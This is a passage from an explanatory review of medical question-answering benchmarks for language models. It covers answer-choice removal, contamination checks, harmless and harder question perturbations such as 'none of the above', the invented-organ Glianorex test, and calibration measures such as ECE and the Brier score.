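| GPT-5-mini | 90.6 | 85.8 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9 | 84.6 | −4.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 87.1 | 83.3 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.4 | 79.9 | −2.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 82.3 | 78.6 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.6 | 70.6 | +5.0 |
| Llama3-Med42 8B | 65.4 | 72.0 | +6.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.6 | 69.9 | +5.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.2 | 73.1 | +8.9 |
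| MediPhi 3.8B | 62.6 | 72.1 | +9.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6 | 67.5 | +11.9 |

Without the answer choices, the five larger models lost less than five points each, and all six small models did better. This seems to contradict the 31-point drop. Three models appear in both studies, so we can see where the difference comes from by comparing their MedQA scores:

| Model | With choices, Nananukul and Kejriwal | Without choices, same study | With choices, Cocchieri and colleagues | Without choices, same study |
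|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.6 | 68.2 | 91.8 | 89.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3 | 62.0 | 85.8 | 83.9 |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5 | 43.1 | 65.7 | 73.0 |

Each GPT-OSS model scores nearly the same in both studies when the answer choices are given, but its scores differ by more than 21 points when they are removed, on almost exactly the same questions. The wording of the questions and the marking must explain the gap. Credit for valid alternative answers can explain only part of it, because at most 10% of answers on any test set reached the second judge.

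Much of the rest probably comes from giving the first judge the answer choices. This in effect makes the item multiple-choice again, with the judge doing the choosing, because an answer only has to be closer to the key than to the three distractors. Suppose a model's answer for the man with painful urination is "urethritis that is not due to gonorrhoea". This names no bacterium, so a judge given only the key, *Chlamydia trachomatis*, might well reject it. A judge that is also given the distractors, lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, will match it to chlamydia.

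The second judge was sometimes lenient too. One MedQA question depends on a picture of a young woman's nails that the dataset doesn't include. GPT-5-mini guessed that the nails pointed to iron deficiency and answered with the blood results of that condition. Its answer matched none of the choices, but the judge accepted it as a valid alternative. A medical expert who reviewed 200 of the second judge's verdicts found about 81% fully correct, 7% partly acceptable and the rest wrong. Human checkers agreed with 95.5% of 300 matches made by the first judge. The judges mostly applied their rules properly, but the rules are lenient.

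Lenient marking may also help to explain why the small models improved. If small models write vaguer answers, they gain more from a judge that matches each answer to the nearest choice. The judge, Qwen3-32B, is several times the size of any of the six small models and may be able to answer the questions itself, which could make it more likely to choose the key when an answer is unclear. Cocchieri and colleagues attribute the improvement to distractors hindering small models, and a plausible wrong choice surely can pull a weak model away from an answer it would otherwise have given.

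MedGemma 4B's results are puzzling. Even with the answer choices, its two MedQA scores differ by 20 points. Cocchieri and colleagues ran the model on their own workstation, while Nananukul and Kejriwal used an outside service. Across all questions, removing the choices lowered the model's score by 40 points in one study and raised it by 5 in the other, so neither figure is a safe basis for conclusions about how medical training affects a model.

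GPT-OSS 120B can probably answer between 68% (with strict marking) and 90% (with lenient marking) of MedQA questions without seeing the answer choices. Even 68% is far above what a model could reach by test-taking tricks, since the model had no choices to use them on.

### People lose points too

Some of the points lost when the choices are removed may still reflect knowledge, because recognising a name is easier than recalling it, for people as well as for models. Singh, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *It is Too Many Options*, built FreeMedQA, a set of questions that each have a free-response and a multiple-choice version, and tested both models and people on it. Without the choices, the models lost 39.4 points on average and the people lost 22.3.

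People lost 22 points without the answer choices, so a drop alone doesn't show a lack of medical knowledge. The extra 17 points that the models lost are better evidence that they depend on the choices more than people do. But the three models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, are now out of date, and the open-ended scores again depend on a model's marking.

Earlier tests of ChatGPT show how much the result varies with the type of question. In *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0's Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)*, removing the answer choices lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 73.1% on 130 questions that take one step of reasoning, and from 83.6% to 57.4% on 61 questions that take several. The researchers classed answers that were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong as indeterminate. Without choices, 51.2% of answers to questions about how to manage a patient were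 correct, 16.2% were incorrect and 32.6% were indeterminate. A judge that can only accept or reject answers has to count the indeterminate ones as correct or incorrect.

In *ChatGPT's performance in German OB/GYN exams*, a 2023 test, accuracy fell only from 84.8% to 80.5% when the answer choices were removed. The researchers had first dropped five questions that asked which answer was incorrect, because they could not mark these without the choices. That left 41 questions, too few to rule out a considerably larger drop.

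### Hiding the question

Cocchieri and colleagues ran the reverse experiment on their three most reliable models, showing the choices but hiding the question. In the prompt, they named the dataset, told the model it had trained on it, and asked it to recall the answer or, failing that, to guess.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU, medical part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 44.1 | 41.4 | 51.8 |
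| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.8 | 39.0 | 52.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.0 | 36.6 | 48.4 |

All of these scores are well above chance. They also beat a program that always answers A, which would get 27.7% on MedQA and 32.2% on the MedMCQA development questions. Those figures differ from 25% because the correct answers aren't spread quite evenly over the letters. Position is not the main clue, because the MedQA scores stayed between 39.6% and 42.7% when the researchers moved every correct choice to D, where it is least often found.

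GPT-5-mini's written reasoning gives some idea of what the other clues are. One set of choices was a foot brace, an operation to fuse joints in the forefoot, an operation to release joint capsules in the foot, and reassurance. The model inferred that the patient was probably a baby with an inward-turning foot, noted that the flexible form of this condition usually goes away without treatment, and correctly chose reassurance. Another set included raised protein in the spinal fluid with a normal cell count, the textbook sign of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The model picked that choice as the likely correct answer.

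Other correct answers were luck. One MedMCQA question is about how long alginate, a material for dental impressions, takes to set at 20 degrees. GPT-5-mini saw only the answer options, which were four lengths of time, and chose the correct one, "3-4 mins", based on how long the muscle relaxant suxamethonium lasts.

The first two examples take medical knowledge, although the model used it to reconstruct an exam question instead of assessing a patient. Many questions that a model can answer from the choices are ones it could also answer from the case. The 50-point gap between GPT-5-mini's 44.1% and its full MedQA score of 94.4% therefore understates how much of the score comes from knowledge.

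A better use of the 44.1% is as a more realistic floor than random guessing. Putting it in place of 25% in the correction for guessing gives

(94.4 − 44.1) ÷ (100 − 44.1) = 90.0%

compared with 92.5% when the floor is 25%. This assumes that the model is as likely to guess well on questions it doesn't know as on the others, which is probably too generous to guessing. Even so, the correction is small for a model near the top of the scale. It would matter much more for a model that scores 60% or 70%, although weaker models may also be worse at reading the choices.

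Singh and colleagues hid more and more of the question stem until none of it was left. With the whole stem hidden, GPT-4o still chose the right answer 37.3% of the time, and the three models averaged 6.7 points above chance. Their free-response scores were close to zero, as expected with no question to answer. Cocchieri and colleagues tested newer models, which scored somewhat higher without seeing the question, but the test items were different and the prompt urged the models to remember.

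### A test about an organ that doesn't exist

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) took all medical facts out of the test. A physician invented an organ called the Glianorex and wrote a short description of its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words. The models then wrote 488 four-choice questions from the textbooks, in the style of the American licensing exam, and translated them into French.

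The researchers gave the questions, but not the textbooks, to fourteen language models. Nobody can know facts about the Glianorex without the textbooks, and guessing should score about 25%, but the models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians who had passed at least one step of the USMLE each answered 100 of the English questions, and both scored 27%. They said they mostly had to guess.

Griot and colleagues looked more closely at DeepSeek-V3 to find out how the models did it. It scored 70.1% with the full questions and 46.5% with only the answer choices. Asking it to reason step by step made almost no difference. In its explanations, the model sometimes invented facts about the organ or assumed that a made-up disease would behave like real diseases of the same type. It also used exam technique, such as picking a highly specific choice when the others were generic, and in one case picked choice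 D because it looked the most "constructed".

GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B scored 39% to 44% on MedQA's real exam questions when they saw only the choices and a prompt encouraged them to remember the answers. DeepSeek-V3 did at least as well, with 46.5%, on questions that could not have been in its training data. Models can evidently beat chance without reading a question, even if they have never seen it before.

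The experiment also helps show what medical training adds. Meerkat-7B, trained only on multiple-choice questions, beat its base model by 18.6% on medical tests. Meditron-7B, trained on a much larger body of clinical text, improved by only 4%. Some of Meerkat's questions came from textbooks, so they taught it some medicine. But Meerkat also beat its base model on the Glianorex questions in English, though not in French. Real medicine is of little direct use on those questions, so some of Meerkat's gain is probably just practice at exams.

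The experiment can't establish that 64% is the score a model with no medical knowledge would get on MedQA. Language models wrote the Glianorex questions, and they may phrase right answers in ways that other language models pick up and physicians don't. GPT-4 Turbo wrote some of the questions and was also one of the fourteen models tested. As precautions, Griot and colleagues used two different models to write the questions and shuffled the choices. They also found that DeepSeek-V3 did not systematically choose longer or shorter answers. But they did not include human-written questions about the organ. Exam boards edit their questions to remove giveaways, and the Glianorex questions may contain more of them, even though two physicians rated those questions highly.

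The questions also contain more real medicine than their subject suggests. The ending of the invented disease name "Glianorexiditis" suggests inflammation, and a model that knows how inflammatory diseases usually behave can guess further from there. Across the models that Griot and colleagues tested, MedQA scores accounted for about 60% of the variation in English Glianorex scores. They take this as a sign that progress on medical tests partly reflects better pattern recognition, but it could equally mean that stronger models are better at both reasoning and medicine. The experiment shows that a model can pass a plausible medical test without knowing the facts being tested, but it doesn't show how many MedQA points models earn that way.

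### Remembering the question

The third route to a right answer is memory. Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, is very likely for the older medical tests because their questions have been free online for years. Developers rarely disclose what they train on, so outside researchers have to look for indirect signs. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite a case from the general MMLU collection, in which researchers hid one wrong choice in each question and asked GPT-4 to fill it in. GPT-4 produced the exact wording 57% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the questions.

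In a different test, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the four choices and asked it to write the question they belonged to. Their judge then decided whether the result tested the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest, on 9.3%. The models also answered more accurately on the questions they could rebuild. In multiple-choice format they averaged 88.4% on those questions and 81.0% on the rest. In the open-ended format the gap was about twice as large, 62.9% compared with 48.4%.

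The two groups would differ in accuracy even if no model had seen any of the questions before, because some questions are easier both to rebuild and to answer. If one of the choices is the spinal fluid pattern of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a model with enough medical knowledge can guess roughly what the question was, and the same knowledge will probably lead it to the right answer. An obscure question with four vague choices is harder both to rebuild and to answer. The difference in accuracy therefore may not mean that contamination raised the scores.

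Comparing models on the same question deals with this problem. If models were answering from memory, those that rebuilt a question should answer it correctly more often than those that didn't. When Nananukul and Kejriwal made this comparison, the link nearly disappeared. The odds of a correct answer were 1.07 times as high for models that had rebuilt the question, which is statistically indistinguishable from no difference.

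Two further checks also suggest that the models were not relying on word-for-word memory. A language model reviewed 120 successful reconstructions in two separate runs. Both runs judged that a model could infer 107 of them from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither run found a distinctive detail of the original. This is weak evidence, since the prompt told the models not to invent details about the patient.

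In the other, stronger check, the researchers took 180 longer questions, gave each model the first half and asked it to complete the text exactly. Half of the requests named the dataset, which should help a model that has memorised it, but the completions overlapped with the real text to the same degree either way. Of the 2,160 completions with the dataset named, only 10 matched the real text nearly word for word.

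Even if memory explained the whole accuracy gap, it would raise the average score by only 1.3 points, from 81.0% on questions the models could not rebuild to 82.3% overall. But contamination could add more than that, because a model may recognise a full question and recall the answer without being able to write the question from its four short choices. A model may also have learned from a reworded copy or a discussion of the question on a student forum, which a test of exact completion would miss.

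New exams offer a cleaner test, because a model can't have memorized questions written after its training data ended. The Spanish medical exams of January 2026 are an example for models trained before then. If a model does as well on a new exam as on older ones of the same kind, memory of particular questions can't explain its score.

A lower score on new questions is harder to interpret, since the questions may be more difficult. For example, the models scored lower on MedBullets than on the older MedQA, but without human scores on both sets, we can't tell whether they had memorised parts of MedQA or MedBullets is harder. The MedBullets questions may not have been new to the models either, since the first ones appeared online before any of these models were released. The most useful new exams are those that large numbers of human candidates also sit, because the candidates' results show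 whether the exam was harder than in other years.

A model can still eliminate wrong choices on an exam it has never seen, so a researcher who wants to rule out both prior exposure and elimination has to use new questions and withhold the choices. Once a new exam is online, developers may collect it for the next round of training. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend that test makers keep some questions private, release others on a dated schedule, and report separately how a model does on questions released after its training data ends.

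## Do the answers hold when the question is changed harmlessly?

A doctor who recognises chlamydia in a man with painful urination will still recognise it if the examiner moves it from choice A to choice D, or numbers the choices I to IV. Researchers call this a perturbation, a change that shouldn't affect whether a competent person answers correctly. A model is robust if it still answers correctly after such a change. Ordinary accuracy can't show robustness, because the test presents each question in only one form.

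Other changes alter the task even though the patient stays the same. If the examiner replaces chlamydia, the correct answer, with "none of the above", the doctor should now choose that, but has to reject every diagnosis on the list instead of picking the best one. Models lose few points on the first kind of change and many on this second kind, so whether they seem robust depends largely on whether the second kind counts as harmless.

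### Seven versions of each question

For ReMedQA, Cocchieri and colleagues gave eleven models every question in seven versions. Two of these are the original and the open-ended version. The other five keep the choices but change how they look or what the model has to do with them:

- **Fixed position:** the correct choice always comes last, as D.
- **No labels:** the choices have no letters, so the model writes out the text of its answer.
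- **Roman numerals:** I to IV replace A to D.
- **Select incorrect:** the model names the three wrong choices.
- **None provided:** the words "None of the provided options" replace the correct choice.

The table gives average accuracy over MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU for four of the models.

| Version | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
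| Original | 90.6 | 88.9 | 82.4 | 64.6 |
| Fixed position | 90.1 | 88.3 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| No labels | 89.3 | 86.0 | 81.1 | 60.1 |
| Roman numerals | 80.8 | 89.0 | 83.0 | 63.5 |
| Select incorrect | 90.1 | 82.2 | 73.8 | 40.7 |
| Open-ended | 85.8 | 84.6 | 79.9 | 69.9 |
| None provided | 64.1 | 55.2 | 42.0 | 5.9 |

Moving the correct choice or removing the letters lowers the three larger models' scores by at most three points. Most models do worse when asked to name the wrong choices, although GPT-5-mini names them almost perfectly. The "none provided" version lowers every score by more than 26 points.

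When the options are labeled with Roman numerals, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini loses almost ten points and its two GPT-OSS models lose about five each, while none of the other eight models loses much more than one. It seems unlikely that the numerals would affect medical knowledge in only one company's models. These models may sometimes still have answered with a letter, which a program looking for a numeral would mark wrong.

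Average accuracy can stay the same even if a model gains some questions and loses others, so Cocchieri and colleagues also follow each question through all seven versions. They use two measures:

ReAcc = (number of items answered correctly in all seven versions) ÷ N

ReCon = (number of items given the same answer in all seven versions) ÷ N

ReCon ignores whether the answer is right. In the "none provided" version, choosing "none" counts as giving the original correct answer.

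GPT-5-mini did best of the eleven models. Its accuracy averaged 84.4% over the seven versions, but it answered only 58.0% of the questions correctly in every version (ReAcc). It gave the same answer in every version on 62.8% of the questions (ReCon), so it changed its answer at least once on about 37% and gave the same wrong answer throughout on roughly 5%. MedGemma 4B did worst, with an average accuracy of 52.1%, a ReAcc of 3.3% and a ReCon of 6.2%. Its general-purpose base model, Gemma 3 4B, did only slightly better, with a ReAcc of 6.3% and a ReCon of 9.2%.

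### How to read an all-or-nothing score

A ReAcc of 58% sounds poor next to an accuracy of 84%, but it would be lower still if the model's errors fell at random. A model that had an 84.4% chance of being right each time, independently of its other answers, would get all seven versions right on

0.844⁷ ≈ 0.305

or about 30% of the questions. GPT-5-mini's 58% is almost twice that. Its errors cluster on the same questions, as they should if it knows some answers securely and others hardly at all.

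A model's ReAcc can't exceed its lowest accuracy on any single version, because a question counts only if the model answers every version correctly. For GPT-5-mini, that limit is 64.1%, its accuracy on "none provided". Its ReAcc is 58.0%, so of the questions it got right in that version, it got about nine in ten right in all six others too (58.0 ÷ 64.1). MedGemma 4B can't score above 5.9%, however consistent it is across the other versions.

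Much of the measured unreliability therefore comes from one of the seven versions, "none provided". When Cocchieri and colleagues leave it out, GPT-5-mini's ReAcc rises to 72.4% and its ReCon to 82.7%, while MedGemma 4B's rise to 24.9% and 30.8%. With all seven versions, two of the three medically trained models are less reliable than the general models they were built from, but without "none provided" all three are more reliable. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that medical training may teach a model to expect a correct answer among the choices, which would fit MedGemma's 5.9%.

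Even the 82.7% probably understates how stable GPT-5-mini is, because the model answered each version only once. Reasoning models generate text with some randomness, so they can answer the same question differently when asked twice. If a model changed its answer on just 2% of questions each time, then over six further attempts it would change its answer at least once on about 11% of questions (1 − 0.98⁶), even with identical wording. Asking each original question seven times would have shown how much of the inconsistency comes from this randomness.

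### When the right answer is missing

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the missing-answer problem on its own. They drew 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct choice in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer for 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of those 68.

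Of the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 55 to 29. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 18 and 25 questions, though the article's text and table don't match on how many each model lost.

The large drops are far too large to be explained by chance, but the evidence on DeepSeek-R1 is weaker. If six of its answers changed from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If seven changed from right to wrong and one from wrong to right, the figure is about 7%. Bedi and colleagues report a significant decline for all six models.

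A model that truly reasons could still score differently on the two versions, though they argue that it should score the same because the clinical reasoning is the same. Many exam questions ask for the *most likely* diagnosis or the *best* next step, which a model can answer by ranking the choices. Once the best choice is gone, the model has to decide whether the second best is good enough, and the question may not give enough information to decide. Of the 100 altered questions, 32 failed the clinician's check, which shows how often this could matter.

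Cocchieri and colleagues made the same replacement in all their questions without such a check, so some of their "none provided" questions probably still have a defensible answer among the remaining choices. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4% on the altered MedQA questions, a drop of 22 points. Part of that drop may come from faulty questions, which would lower a strong model's score the most because it makes few other mistakes.

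The clinician's check seems to make little difference for a weaker model. Three studies, one of them on Polish exams, ran this kind of test on Llama 3.3 70B, and its starting score was similar in all three.

| Questions | Could the model reason first? | Original | "None" as the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 from MedQA, checked by a clinician | yes | 80.9 | 42.7 |
| 1,259 from MedQA, unchecked | yes | 83.1 | 41.7 |
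| Polish final medical exam, in English | no | 82.6 | 14.1 |

The first two rows nearly agree, so faulty questions don't explain Llama's drop. The third row comes from *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), which restricted the output to a single letter, and the score fell much further. The Polish exam also has different questions, with five choices instead of four, but the lack of room to reason is a likely cause of the larger drop. To choose "none", a model has to check and reject every other choice, which is hard to do in one step.

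A score of 14.1% is below the 20% expected from random guessing, and MedGemma 4B's 5.9% in ReMedQA is far below the 25% expected there. A model that simply didn't know the answers would choose "none" about as often as any other option, but these models choose it less often.

A tendency to choose "none" can also be mistaken for skill. MediPhi, a small medical model, scored 33.5% on the original Polish-language final exam and 61.0% when a "none" option replaced the correct answer. Lasik and colleagues conclude that it was biased towards "none". On the English version, it showed no such bias and its score fell from 63.5% to 20.1%.

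"None" was the right answer to every altered question in all three studies, so a program that always chose it would score 100%. ReAcc doesn't detect this either, because the other versions of the question don't offer "none" as a choice. A better test would add "none" to every question and make it correct in only some of them. Otherwise, the score reflects both medical knowledge and a tendency to choose or avoid "none".

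### Four changes to the Polish exams

The Polish study, from June 2026, is the largest of these tests. Lasik and colleagues collected 38,431 questions from the final exams for medical and dental graduates and from specialist exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff. They could change 68% of the questions in one of four ways, and they tested 21 models. Apart from replacing the right answer with "none", they made these changes:

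- Some questions list numbered statements and offer combinations such as "1, 3 and 4" as choices. The researchers removed the combinations, and the model had to name every true statement.
- Others include a choice such as "answers C and D are correct". The researchers removed it and asked for all the correct answers.
- A third group became open-ended questions, which a model judge marked.

The best model, Qwen3.5 122B, averaged 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% after the first three kinds of change (the "none" replacement and the two above that ask for complete sets). The next table shows its scores on the English version of the final medical exam.

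| Change | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name every true statement | 83.5 | 63.0 |
| Name every correct choice | 82.1 | 51.2 |
| Right answer replaced by "none" | 89.0 | 57.0 |

Unlike a new label, these changes make the question harder. A guess is right 20% of the time with five choices, but only about 3% of the time with five statements, because there are 31 possible sets of true ones. The old combinations also helped a candidate who was sure of only two statements, because those two could rule out most of the choices.

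Requiring the complete set of correct answers is another all-or-nothing rule. If a model judges each of five statements correctly 91% of the time, independently, it will get all five right on about 62% of the questions. Qwen's 63.0% is therefore consistent with fairly good knowledge of the individual facts. Whether partial knowledge should get credit depends on how the model will be used. A doctor who remembers four of five drugs that interact with warfarin, a blood thinner, can still harm a patient by prescribing the fifth.

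On the open-ended questions, Qwen3.5 122B averaged 63.1%. Lasik and colleagues don't give its score on the same questions with answer choices, so this result doesn't show whether removing the choices lowered accuracy. They compared their judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with medical experts on 743 answers from other models. The experts accepted 220 answers and the judge accepted 270, which suggests that the judge's marking was slightly generous. The experts objected mainly to clinical mistakes and invented or misused Polish medical terms, while the judge relied more on how closely the wording matched the reference answer.

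Memorised answers probably don't account for the drops. The researchers tested six models on exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026, using a quiz designed to detect questions a model has seen before. They found only limited signs of exposure, and no clear decline for the newest exam. If the models had learned the older exams from the web, the 2026 edition should have shown far fewer signs of exposure.

Lasik and colleagues also found that a seemingly harmless detail of the instruction affected the models' answers. An earlier evaluation of the Polish exams had included a sample answer in its prompt to show the format, and models tended to choose the letter in the sample. When Lasik and colleagues simplified the instruction and allowed the models to output only valid answers, average accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.8% to 55.8% for Meditron3 70B, a medical model, and from 39.4% to 57.1%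 for the Polish model PLLuM 70B. PLLuM had trailed another Polish model, Bielik 11B, by more than 15 points under the old instruction, but now led it by about one.

Qwen3.5 9B's score on the English final medical exam rose from 2.4% with the old instruction to 78.5% with the new one. Random guessing on a five-choice exam would score about 20%, so the program must have failed to find valid answers in most of the model's responses. The stronger models' scores changed much less. Qwen3.5 122B scored 75.8% with the old instruction and 75.1% with the new one.

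### Testing the assumptions behind an exam

An examiner who passes a student assumes that the student would also have passed a slightly different exam. Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, split this into three assumptions and test each one on language models. The first is that a correct answer comes from applying knowledge, not remembering the answer. The second is that the student would give the same answer if the problem were put in a different form. The third is that the student can tell when none of the choices is correct.

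They began with questions that the models had answered correctly, taken from MedQA, MedBullets, the professional medicine part of MMLU and a set of difficult cases from *JAMA*. For the five larger models, they used 100 questions per set, all of which all five models had answered correctly. They asked each question five times and took the majority answer, which removes much of the run-to-run noise that affects ReMedQA.

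Wen and colleagues tested the first assumption by shuffling the answer choices. The larger models mostly kept their answers, but the small ones often did not. Wen and colleagues infer that the small models had memorised answers and repeated them without adjusting to the new order. A tendency to pick certain letters would produce the same pattern, and Lasik and colleagues found such tendencies in their models. A small model that tends to pick B will get some questions right because the answer happens to be B, then get them wrong when the shuffle moves the answer to another letter. Because the test includes only questions that the model first got right, it includes these lucky answers but leaves out the questions that the model got wrong by picking B.

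For the second assumption, the models had to identify true or false answers instead of picking the best choice. Most of the larger models stayed consistent when they had to find the true answer and could see the other choices. With the other choices hidden, OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model QwQ became much less consistent, although both are reasoning models. The pattern reversed on false answers, where o1 and QwQ stayed consistent but Llama 3.3 70B and a reasoning version of it did not. It is difficult to draw a general lesson about reasoning and robustness from these results.

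The third test, which removed the right answer from the choices, gave the clearest result. All eight models were often inconsistent, even when "None of the Above" was among the choices. When only the instructions said that the models could reject every choice, most gave the right response less than 40% of the time. They had answered these questions correctly when the right choice was present, so a lack of medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the errors.

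This also matters outside exams, because software that asks a model to match patients to one of six listed conditions will sometimes be used on a patient who has a seventh. A model that picks the nearest of the six would make an error that couldn't be predicted from its exam score.

### Questions with images

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran stress tests on questions that combine text with a medical image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. Their results don't transfer directly to MedQA, which is text only, but one test changed only the order of the five answer choices. It used 175 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians had judged impossible to answer without the image.

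After shuffling, accuracy with the image rose for four of the five models. GPT-5 went from 66.3% to 70.9%, and only o4-mini fell, from 58.9% to 55.4%. Shuffling shouldn't make a question easier, so these changes are probably noise. With 175 questions, the 95% interval is about seven points either side of the score.

Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0% after the answer options were shuffled, and o3's fell from 37.7% to 31.4%, while o4-mini's stayed at 33.7%. Gu and colleagues think the drops show that models rely on the position of the answer. They may be right, but the drops are small for a test of this size, and the models could only guess without the image.

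Replacing the wrong choices has a larger effect. Gu and colleagues swapped all four wrong choices for irrelevant ones from other questions. With the image, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 90.9%, since the wrong answers were now easy to rule out. Without the image, it fell to 20.0%, which is chance level. The original wrong choices had evidently helped the model guess the answer, much as the choices in ReMedQA did when the researchers hid the question. Accuracy should fall to chance once those clues are gone, so the result shows a flaw in the questions more than in the model.

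The researchers also replaced one distractor with the word "Unknown". Without the image, "Unknown" is arguably the most honest choice, but GPT-5's score rose from 37.7% to 42.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 37.1% to 45.7%, so they can't have chosen it very often. GPT-4o frequently refused to answer when the image was missing, so it scored only 3.4%. Those refusals count as errors, although a doctor would be right to decline to diagnose a rash from a missing photograph.

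In a further test on 40 questions, Gu and colleagues replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5 scored 83.3% with the original images and 51.7% with the new ones. This is a useful check on whether a model uses the image, but it doesn't test robustness to harmless changes, because the correct answer changes. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read.

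### How much of this is the model's fault?

None of these teams gave the altered questions to people, so there is no human score to compare with. Wen and colleagues guess that people would do well when the right choice is missing, because people are better at applying what they know than at remembering everything. They also guess that people would become inconsistent if an examiner added "none of the above" and left the right answer in place, since students learn to treat that choice as a possible trick. FreeMedQA showed that people do lose points when the choices are removed, so models may lose some of their points simply because the task is harder.

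These studies also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026. Bedi and colleagues and Wen and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Gu and colleagues' newest model was GPT-5, and Cocchieri and colleagues used GPT-5-mini with little time to reason. The Polish study is recent but leaves out the leading commercial models. The strongest models may well do better, particularly as the two reasoning models in Bedi and colleagues' test lost the fewest points. But reasoning models can still have this weakness. GPT-5-mini is one, and its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 64.1% when the correct choice was removed.

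The best-supported finding is that models tend to avoid rejecting every choice, even when none is correct. Four teams found this with different questions and wordings, and it appears on questions that a clinician had checked. In several models it also pushes the score below chance, which harder questions alone can't do. The size of the effect in current leading models is unknown.

The evidence that models are fragile more generally is weaker. When the change really is cosmetic, strong models keep nearly all their accuracy, and the exceptions look more like formatting failures than medical ones. Small models are less stable. Testing them a few more times with shuffled choices and a different prompt takes little effort and would reveal a good deal that a single accuracy score does not show.

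## Does accuracy show how sure a model is, or how harmful its errors are?

Suppose two models choose chlamydia for the man with painful urination. The first gives it a probability of 35%, just ahead of the other choices, and the second gives it 99%. Both get one point. A wrong choice would score zero at any level of confidence, whether it led to an unnecessary blood test or an untreated infection. Accuracy therefore doesn't show how likely a particular answer is to be wrong or how harmful the error would be, both of which a doctor would want to know before relying on it.

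### Measuring confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. If fewer are, the model is overconfident.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

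ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. An ECE of 0.05 means confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence pᵢ in each chosen answer and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

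Lower is better for both measures. Take two invented models that each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first states 90% confidence every time, so its ECE is 0. The second always states 99%, so its ECE is 0.09. Their Brier scores are

0.9 × (0.90 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.90 − 0)² = 0.090

0.9 × (0.99 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.99 − 0)² = 0.098

The first model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 100 wrong answers, because it is the same for every answer, right or wrong. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, compare this to a weather forecast that gives the long-run average every day.

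Suppose a third model also gets 900 answers right. Its stated confidence is 98% on 800 questions, of which it gets 784 right, and 58% on the other 200, of which it gets 116 right. A doctor who checked only those 200 answers would find 84 of the 100 errors.

| Invented model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% confident | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| Always 99% confident | 90% | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.50 |
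| 98% or 58% confident | 90% | 0 | 0.064 | 0.86 |

The last column measures discrimination, the ability to give right answers more confidence than wrong ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, as McKinney and colleagues point out, so it is best to report it alongside a separate measure of each.

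### Where the confidence figure comes from

Evaluators can read a model's confidence from the probability it gives to the letter it chooses. This measure is precise and needs no extra questions, but it isn't always available. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) leaves OpenAI's reasoning models out of part of its study because the company does not release their probabilities. The probability can also mislead when a model reasons before answering. Once the model has written that the answer is chlamydia, it will usually give the matching letter a probability near 100%, whatever doubts came up earlier.

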